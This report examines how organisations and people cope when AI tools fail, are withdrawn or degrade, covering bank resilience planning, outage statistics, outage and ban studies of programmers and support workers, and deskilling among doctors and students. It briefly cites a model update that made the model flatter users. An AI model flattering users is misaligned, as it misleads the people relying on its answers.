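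The gap in scores also changes over time. The investor Tunguz calculates that the best open-weight model reached about 80% of the top closed model's score in late May, but averaged 71% over the thirteen weeks to mid-August, a period that included the release of Fable 5. A fallback that hasn't changed can therefore quickly become a worse substitute when a better closed model comes out and customers get used to it.

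Running such a model takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 consists of 744 billion numbers. Storing them at one byte each would take the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips, and answering queries would take more. Most firms would rent these chips from a cloud company, which in Europe is often American. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warned that nobody should count on commercial developers to keep publishing their weights.

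### How financial regulators plan for a lost supplier

Banks already have to plan for losing a supplier of any kind. Britain's financial regulators require them to identify their important business services, such as making payments, and to set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption they could accept. Banks must then list the people, systems and suppliers that each service needs and show that the service would stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The European Union has had similar rules since January 2025. The British Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical if its failure would threaten the whole financial system, and the supplier must then follow a separate set of rules.

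Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that banks often leave AI out of this planning. By Shelby's account, one department checks whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, another prepares for breakdowns, and the two seldom share a list. A model can pass all of the first department's checks while the second does not know what the bank would do without it. Shelby has not surveyed banks to find out how common the problem is.

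His remedy is to sort every use of AI by *criticality* and *substitutability*. Criticality is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI failed. Substitutability has three grades. A use is substitutable if the bank could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if it could fall back on staff or simpler software within the impact tolerance, and irreducible if it could do neither. Critical, irreducible uses form Tier 1, which the bank's board should know about and try to shrink. Critical uses with a fallback form Tier 2, and the bank has to rehearse the fallback. Less critical uses go into Tier 3 if irreducible and Tier 4 if easy to replace.

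One of Shelby's examples is a bank that screens payments for signs of crime. It used to apply fixed rules, such as flagging any large transfer to a new recipient, but now uses a machine-learning model. Criticality is high because the bank cannot safely let payments through unscreened. Substitutability depends on what happened to the old rules. The model belongs in Tier 1 if the bank scrapped them and has nothing else, or in Tier 2 if somebody has kept them up to date.

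A rehearsal may show that even Tier 2 is too optimistic. Suppose the bank allows no flagged payment to wait more than a day. The model flags 1,000 payments a day, the most the analysts can check, while the cruder rules flag 3,000. After the first day without the model, 2,000 payments would be left over, and the analysts would need two more days to clear them even if no others came in. The bank would break its own limit despite having kept the cruder rules as a fallback. Shelby does not count a fallback without the staff to run it, so the model would go into Tier 1 until the bank found more analysts or better rules.

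He also wants banks to add up everything that depends on one supplier. A model that answers customers, helps staff write reports and reads documents from new clients might not be critical in any of these roles, but the bank would lose all three at once. The events of June suggest that banks should also add up their dependencies by country. A European bank that used Claude and kept GPT as its spare would have two suppliers, but the US government could restrict both. In late June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at that government's request.

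### Wrong answers without an outage

A bank may have more trouble with a model that keeps answering but gets worse, which Shelby calls *silent degradation*, than with one that disappears, because everyone notices a disappearance. Performance could fall because criminals change their methods or because the supplier replaces the model behind the same web address. Suppose the screening model used to catch 90 of every 100 criminal payments and now catches 60, but still replies within milliseconds and in the right format. If the bank defines its impact tolerance in hours of outage, its records will show no problem. GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, would have passed the same kind of test.

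Shelby therefore wants the tolerance to cover correctness as well. The bank would decide in advance how many errors amount to a failure, test for them continually, and switch to the fallback when the model exceeds that number. One method is to mix in cases whose answers the bank already knows. With 100 of these, a drop from 90 caught to 60 would be unmistakable, but a drop to 85 could easily be chance. The bank would need several hundred cases to be reasonably sure that a drop that small was real.

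Planted cases work best when the model has changed. They are less useful when criminals change their methods, because a model can keep catching every old trick in the test while missing the new ones. The bank would learn about those from customers who report missing money, perhaps weeks later. It can get an earlier hint by watching whether payments start to look different from the ones the developers used to train the model. Shelby concedes that all of this is much harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier, who may change it without telling anyone.

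## What happens to work when AI tools fail or are banned

An ordinary outage is much shorter than the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, but it takes away a tool that people have used for months. Outages also happen often enough for researchers to compare how people work during hours with and without AI. A 2023 ban in Italy let them make that comparison over four weeks.

### How often AI services fail

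Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service is not working. It analysed American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and counted a day as a disruption when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four leading AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

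This count may exaggerate how much reliability got worse. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025 and then gained users quickly. If Ookla took the median over the whole period, a minor fault in March 2026 could cross the threshold because many more users were there to report it. ChatGPT's threshold is so high that a day with 10,000 reports would not count, since its median in April 2026 was 1,166 reports a day.

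The companies' own figures measure how long their services were available, rather than how many users complained. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. By early September the figure had improved to 99.5%, or about 11 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. ChatGPT's was 99.64%, or about eight hours. These are averages across models and types of customer, so some people lost more time and others less.

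A second AI subscription does not always help during an outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within a few hours of each other, and the reported faults at ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for 78 minutes. dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) mentioned speculation that Microsoft's Azure cloud was the cause. Notebookcheck found nothing about it in Azure's public incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause. Cloud failures can take down AI services, and customers rarely know which cloud their supplier depends on. In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe said that businesses using AI take on the cloud company's risks as well as the AI provider's.

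### Traders who write code with AI

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, describes a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 interrupted services that programmers use from 17 model developers, and each interruption lasted between one hour and a day. In about 14% of all hours, at least one of the 17 had such an outage.

Wu used the registry to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record of transactions that anyone can read). Many of the programs do arbitrage, buying a token where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive in a single transaction. The blockchain records when each program is published and every trade it makes, so Wu could study the writing of software separately from its use.

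For each day, Wu counted how many of 8,997 blockchain addresses released a new trading program. A statistical model estimated how that number changed with the hours that OpenAI's or Anthropic's coding services were down on the same day and the three days before. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number fell to an estimated 67% of its usual level. It was 82% one day later, 66% two days later and 123% three days later, although the 82% and 123% could be due to chance. Over the four days together, the number was about 15% below normal, with a margin of error from almost no drop to a 31% drop.

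The size of the drop is plausible. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, because people still had to do the other steps. If losing AI undid these gains, code changes would fall to 36% of their present level and releases to 77%. Wu's figure of 67% is a little lower, but its margin of error, from 49% to 92%, includes 77%.

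Meanwhile, programs already on the blockchain kept trading. During outages at any of the 17 developers, arbitrage ran at 99% of its normal rate. These programs could not have relied on a language model during a trade, because a winning program has to act within milliseconds and a model takes seconds to respond. The result therefore doesn't show that software that does rely on a model would keep working. A customer-service bot that calls a model for every reply would stop at once.

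Wu cannot see which traders use AI and infers AI use from the drop in releases. During the outages, the same people released programs that do not trade at 94% of their usual rate, a shortfall that could be chance. That suggests the outages did not just keep people off the blockchain, though it is odd that outages would delay only trading programs, unless the other programs need less new code. The result was also weaker on Base, a cheaper blockchain, where new trading programs appeared at their normal hourly rate during outages and only some narrower measures fell.

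One kind of trade, liquidation, did decline. In a liquidation, a program repays part of a risky loan and receives the borrower's collateral at a discount. During outages, liquidations fell to between a quarter and a half of their normal number, depending on the comparison days. Wu does not explain the drop. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the chance timing of the outages may be part of the reason.

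### Four days without language models

The blockchain doesn't show what the traders did while they waited, but *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected first-hand accounts from people who went without language models. Eleven frequent users in South Korea stopped using them for four consecutive working days. One broke the rules, and the remaining ten were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, at least five a day, and were interviewed for about an hour afterwards.

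Several participants put work off until the study was over or dropped it. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that the emails did not have to be perfect. A teacher had not realised how long it would take to find materials, and had to change her schedule or work overtime. Participants were reluctant to burden other people by asking for help, but two who did ask found it more useful than asking a model. Some participants understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

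A sample of ten people is too small to show how common such reactions are, especially since Oh and colleagues looked for people who relied heavily on the tools. The study also had no comparison group. Each participant had to write at least five diary entries a day for four days, so the total of 200 entries is the required minimum and does not measure how often anyone missed the tool.

The study probably also missed the times when going without AI would have been hardest. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Both were judging their own abilities, which nobody tested.

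### Support agents who stayed fast

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found workers who coped well with outages of their AI assistant. The study covered 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large software company. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's models, read the chats and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. With its help they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most.

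The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could take. During outages, workers' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they got the tool, which suggests they had not only been copying its suggestions. Workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they got it, but after three months they clearly were. The gain appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month, but not among those who had often ignored them.

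Some of this has to be an artefact, because the same workers' chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was running, and an outage cannot have made them faster. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors note that the estimates are noisy and that customers may have asked different kinds of questions during outages. They also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they could measure speed but not quality. People who follow suggestions may also be quick learners. But the gain grew with months of use, which is hard to explain if nobody learned anything.

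The job also kept these workers in practice. Even on a normal day, the assistant offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats, and workers adopted only 38% of its suggestions. So they handled conversations on their own every day, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to run the process by hand for part of each shift. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an AI agent gets much less of this practice, so the studies of lasting skill loss among doctors and students are a better guide to that case.

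### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Two teams of researchers used the ban as a natural experiment and came to opposite conclusions about beginner programmers. Both compared the change in Italian programmers' activity on GitHub with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all the countries alike.

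In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. They found no clear effect on output overall, though Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other problems on a project). Italian users with newer accounts became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, but acknowledge that it may just have been a distraction.

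*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. Ital’s users produced 6.4% less during the ban. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not clearly change among the rest.

The contradiction can't be explained by one team having looked at days and the other at months, because Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8% in the first week of the ban, which included all four of Kreitmeir and Raschky's days. The teams chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. They also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A beginner could work on more days and still produce less, but Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they used counts, so the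 contradiction remains.

The two papers even disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe yet. Both papers agree that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot kept working. Some Italians also got round the ban, and Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped within days.

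Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. That increase came after the ban ended, and knowledge sharing had not clearly fallen during the ban, so something else may have caused the increase. Their finding that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages passes only a lenient statistical test.

The larger, longer study is better evidence about total output, but the effect on beginners is unsettled. The 6% loss came from losing access to a chatbot that people consulted now and then in 2023. Programmers now leave whole tasks to AI agents, so their output could fall much more without those agents.

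### Developers who would not work without AI

A randomised trial avoids many of these disputes. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

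METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable. The returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect.

The main problem with METR's trial was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others submitted such tasks but left them unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned this way. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured.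 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The refusals are good evidence of what developers prefer. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though METR would have paid $900 for the extra 18 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

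Neither developer claimed to be unable to do the work, and the first even estimated how long it would take. Developers who refuse to write code by hand may have lost none of their skill, or they may have lost a good deal of it without knowing, since they seldom try. METR's trial cannot distinguish these cases, because developers held back or left unfinished the tasks that would have told them apart. It is also unclear how many would have agreed to work by hand for $150 an hour, or for $500.

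The removal test measures what people could do without AI if they had to, so a strong preference for using it matters only if it would persist when they had no choice. An employer whose AI tools were permanently unavailable would not offer staff the choice METR offered.

### From a lost day to a lost year

Outage studies measure the first hours or days after a team loses its AI tools, when the harm can be larger or smaller than the lasting harm. Suppose a team could do 70% of its usual work without AI, so losing the tool permanently would reduce its output by 30%. On the day of an outage, it might do only 40%, because it leaves the tasks that AI speeds up most until the next day. A researcher who looked only at that day would record a 60% loss. A researcher who looked at the whole week might find no loss, because the team could catch up by doing 15% more on each of the other four days.

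Wu's traders and the participants in the diary study both seem to have postponed work. But Wu followed releases for only four days, so the missing 15% may have come later or not at all.

A longer outage could also be easier or harder to handle than a short one for other reasons. A short outage interrupts people mid-task without warning, whereas in a month they could revive old methods, hire help or simplify the product. But during a short outage people can rely on finished work, such as the trading programs that kept running, and those programs would eventually go out of date if nobody could replace them. The customer-support workers had recent practice to draw on. In a longer outage, their skills might fade, or improve because they had to use them.

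The Italian ban is the only one of these cases that lasted for weeks, and output neither recovered nor declined steadily during it. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was down 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Only the first week's drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. Because there were so many ways around the ban, the later estimates may reflect the use of virtual private networks more than adaptation.

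A company with many similar teams could run an experiment to test how AI outages and bans affect work. Suppose 90 teams agree to take part before they know their group. Thirty keep their AI tools throughout, thirty lose them without warning on a few single days, and thirty lose them for three months. Assigning whole teams stops people from passing work to a teammate who still has AI, and having teams take work as it comes from customers stops them from holding back awkward tasks. The company would have to pay people enough to stay in the experiment, and the researchers would count anyone who left as part of their original group, as medical trials do.

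The researchers would record the work finished, the work waiting and the hours spent. Outside experts would grade the quality without knowing which group had produced it. If the three-month teams started badly but were close to normal by the end, the company would have needed AI only until it reorganised. If their backlog grew every week, or their error rate stayed above what customers could accept, the company would be fully dependent on AI. Comparing these teams with the single-day teams would show how far an ordinary outage study misjudges the longer-term effect. Losing AI everywhere would still be harder than this experiment, because every company would be trying to hire the same people.

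Adding a bonus would show whether people were unwilling or unable to work without AI. Towards the end, the company would give the three-month teams standard tasks to do without AI, and offer a randomly chosen half of the people a large bonus for correct work. If the bonus closed most of the gap with what the teams used to achieve with AI, they had mainly been unwilling. If people tried hard for the money and still failed, the company would know which tasks it could no longer do without AI.

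## Loss of skill among doctors and students who use AI

A developer who refuses to work without AI may still be fully capable of doing so. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the tool and preferably compare the results with their performance before they had it. A team in Poland did this with doctors who look for early signs of bowel cancer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

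During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first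 100 procedures after the change, while doctors were getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the change, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If a loss of skill caused the drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

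Other things changed at the same time, though. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The reason for referral is unknown for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also names the season as a possible cause.

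Chance may have played a part too, because the centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI. Among the doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the lost detections came from the five women, whose rate had started well above the men's.

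On days with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is a smaller share than they had found without any AI in the autumn, although the difference could be due to chance. The lower rate would fit either fewer adenomas among the winter patients or a real loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

Even if AI did cause the drop, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. A lapse of attention would be just as bad for the patient, but it should be much quicker to correct than a forgotten skill.

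### What happened in Norway when the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that is easier to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory report.

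The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a modest lasting loss but not with one as large as the Polish drop, if the two measures are comparable.

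The results of the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it. Some had found its sound signal disturbing. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors kept using AI on some patients and their detection rates without it did not decline.

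Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. The study included only six doctors, so the difference may have come from the doctors themselves rather than their training.

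None of these doctors went years without working unaided. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a better example of deskilling through disuse. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, with no AI in it, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### The Turkish school experiment

Students who use AI can fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students did practice exercises and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises.

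The researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups for the practice period. One group had only its books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

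During practice, students with books alone scored 28 out of 100, those with GPT Base scored 14 points higher, and those with GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher. On the exam, the students with books averaged 32. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored about five points less, the 17% drop that later papers often quote. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the group with books. The GPT Base students did not think they had learned less.

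Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct ones. GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time, so its students might have done badly because it taught them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base had often been wrong about the matching exercise. They found no clear effect from its reasoning errors and at most a weak effect from its arithmetic errors. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", so they probably did badly because they copied answers instead of thinking through the problems.

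A five-point loss on a test taken minutes after practice is a poor guide to what students will know a year later. But the experiment is strong evidence about what caused the loss, because the researchers decided which classes got which program.

### Results from 2026

Later experiments suggest that AI's effect on skill depends largely on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave American adults fraction problems, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had been given the assistant solved 71% of those last problems, compared with 77% for those who worked without it throughout. Among those given the assistant, people who said they had mainly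 asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. The participants had missed some practice, and perhaps no longer felt like making an effort when they would be paid the same whether or not their answers were right. They also chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so the less motivated may have been the ones who asked for answers.

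In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Most of those who used AI had asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but that advantage had gone a week later.

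The time limit may account for much of the difference from the Turkish result. Students who saved time on writing would have had to wait if they finished early, and many used the time to read more. They were also paid according to how well they did. Teenagers doing homework can spend the time they save on other things.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in one Chinese county over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, judging by classmates who never took up AI. The penalty on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, 24% for high school and 18% for college.

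About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework faster than even the quickest students without AI, and they account for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Five months of AI use lowered students' exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers seem to be adapting.

These effects are very large, and nobody assigned the students to use AI. Losing interest in school may lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. But the pattern agrees with the Turkish experiment, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found something similar in millions of exercises on a commercial mathematics platform. There is less evidence on how long the damage lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports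 a 120-person experiment by Barcaui in which participants who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

### A mathematical model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out where all this leads. Their model takes its inspiration from bacteria that live inside insects and have lost the genes for whatever their hosts provide. It follows two quantities, both between 0 and 1. H is a person's skill, where 1 is full competence, and D is the share of the work that the person delegates to AI. Skill changes according to this equation:

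dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens only in the share of work that people still do themselves, 1 − D, and slows as they approach full competence. It is also slow for beginners, because people in the model learn by building on what they already know. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, stands for what schooling or training can give someone who starts with no skill. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

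Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.02 per week, and a person with a skill of 0.9 delegates half the work. In one week, the person gains 0.05 × 0.91 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.002, through learning and loses 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.009, through forgetting. Their skill therefore falls by about 0.007, to 0.893.

Delegation has its own rule:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability, on the same scale as human skill, and D̄ is the average delegation among everyone. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and less when it is worse. Other people's delegation also influences them, with strength δ, and this influence can only increase how much they delegate. The factors D and 1 − D make delegation change slowly when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

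Colleagues' delegation has a surprisingly strong influence in the paper's standard settings, where γ and δ are both 0.5. A person's delegation falls only if their lead over the AI is larger than the average delegation. Once colleagues delegate half their work, even a fully competent person (H = 1) will delegate more and more to an AI at 0.6. Some offices may work like this, but Park and colleagues did not estimate the strength of the effect from any office.

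### The threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with AI of different abilities. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's ability, K, was below 0.80. It ended at about 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They conclude that skill collapses abruptly when K passes a threshold near 0.85. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

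They concede that the existing data support the rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which is a hypothesis derived from the model. But even the rates are weakly supported, because each comes from a single number. The rate for doctors, 0.02 per week, would by itself produce the whole Polish drop in 12 weeks, which leaves none of the drop to be explained by the screening pause or chance. For students, they treat the 17% in Turkey as skill lost over four sessions. But each session had its own topic and exam, and the 17% is an average over the four. It measures how much less students learned in a session, so it is not a rate of forgetting.

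The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations that add random variation to the equations and start people at a skill of about 0.8, with a tenth of their work already delegated. In the equations alone, a population that starts out skilled and delegates little stays skilled for any K below 1.

The paper also measures K for real AI models, so they can be compared with the threshold. Park and colleagues divide a model's score by that of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and average the results. GPT-4 had a K of 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its law score. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. In the simulations, people who work alongside an AI with a K of 0.95 end up with less than 5% of full skill.

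No such collapse has happened among doctors or programmers in the years since GPT-4. Park and colleagues could answer that the collapse takes longer, or that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work, which they say themselves. Their forecast is hard to refute because they do not say how long each of the simulation's 200 time steps lasts. If a step is a week, the simulation covers less than four years and the damage should be plain by now. If a step is a month, it covers almost 17 years and it is too early to tell.

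For a broader test, Park and colleagues used mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The skill equation fitted 102 scores well with only three adjustable numbers. But nobody had measured how much work the students delegated, so the researchers used the spread of the internet instead. Students can use the internet to learn mathematics as well as to avoid it, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. The researchers also put internet use directly into the skill equation and left out the delegation rule. K appears only in that rule, so even a perfect fit could not show a threshold in K.

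### Whether lost skill comes back

The paper's most alarming claim is that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Its own equation says otherwise. If the AI disappears, D is 0 and there is no more forgetting. The time that skill then needs to grow from nothing to a level H is:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

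With α at 0.05 per week and ε at 0.01, people's skill recovers from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 weeks. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps, but that is how long skill would take to reach 1 if it kept growing at its slow initial rate. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 steps, which matches the equation if recovery starts from 0.01 instead of 0.

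Recovery would be faster than the loss. At the Polish rate of forgetting, the skill of a person who delegated everything would take about 225 weeks to fall from 0.9 to 0.01, and about 121 weeks without AI to return to 0.9. The value of α is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast people relearn a skill they had handed over to AI. Real recovery could be much slower.

The loss is irreversible in the model only under further assumptions. One is that no teachers and no useful books or recordings survive, which would bring ε close to zero. That might happen to a rare craft, but it is unlikely to happen to mathematics. Another is that the AI stays available and people keep using it, so they never have to recover the skill. This is quite plausible, but they would be choosing not to relearn the skill, which is no reason to expect that they could not do so if the AI were gone.

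### AI that fails now and then

If practice preserves skill, an AI that sometimes breaks down might be better for its users than one that never does. Park and colleagues find this in their simulations. With K at 0.9, simulated users whose AI always works end up with a skill of 0.13, while those whose AI is unavailable in a quarter of time steps end up at 0.35, which is still low.

In the simulation, people do all the work themselves whenever the AI is down. In real outages, many put the work off until the AI comes back, so they get less practice than in the simulation. A failure that forces them to act at once, such as the software stopping in the middle of a colonoscopy, would give them that practice but put the patient at risk.

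An AI's wrong answers can teach users to check its work only if they notice the errors, and beginners often can't. The Turkish students' assistant was wrong about half the time, and they still learned less than students with books. Their exam results were no better on the kinds of problem it most often got wrong.

### Compulsory practice

A planned drill gives people the same practice as an outage, without the surprise. Park and colleagues simulated rules that make people do a fixed share of their work without AI, again with K at 0.9. Skill ended at 0.16 without a rule, at 0.31 when people did a fifth of their work unaided (roughly one day a week), and at 0.53 when they did two-fifths. They correctly say that the one-day rule preserves 92% more skill, but they are wrong to say that it preserves most of people's capability. Only the strictest of these rules keeps skill above 0.5, the level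 they treat as resilient.

The real remedy could be better or worse than that, because the equation uses the share of work that people do unaided, not the amount. Suppose a doctor does 100 colonoscopies a month without AI and then adds another 100 with it. In the model, her D rises from 0 to 0.5 and, with the same α and β as above, her skill falls towards 0.6. That decline seems implausible, because she still gets as much unaided practice as before.

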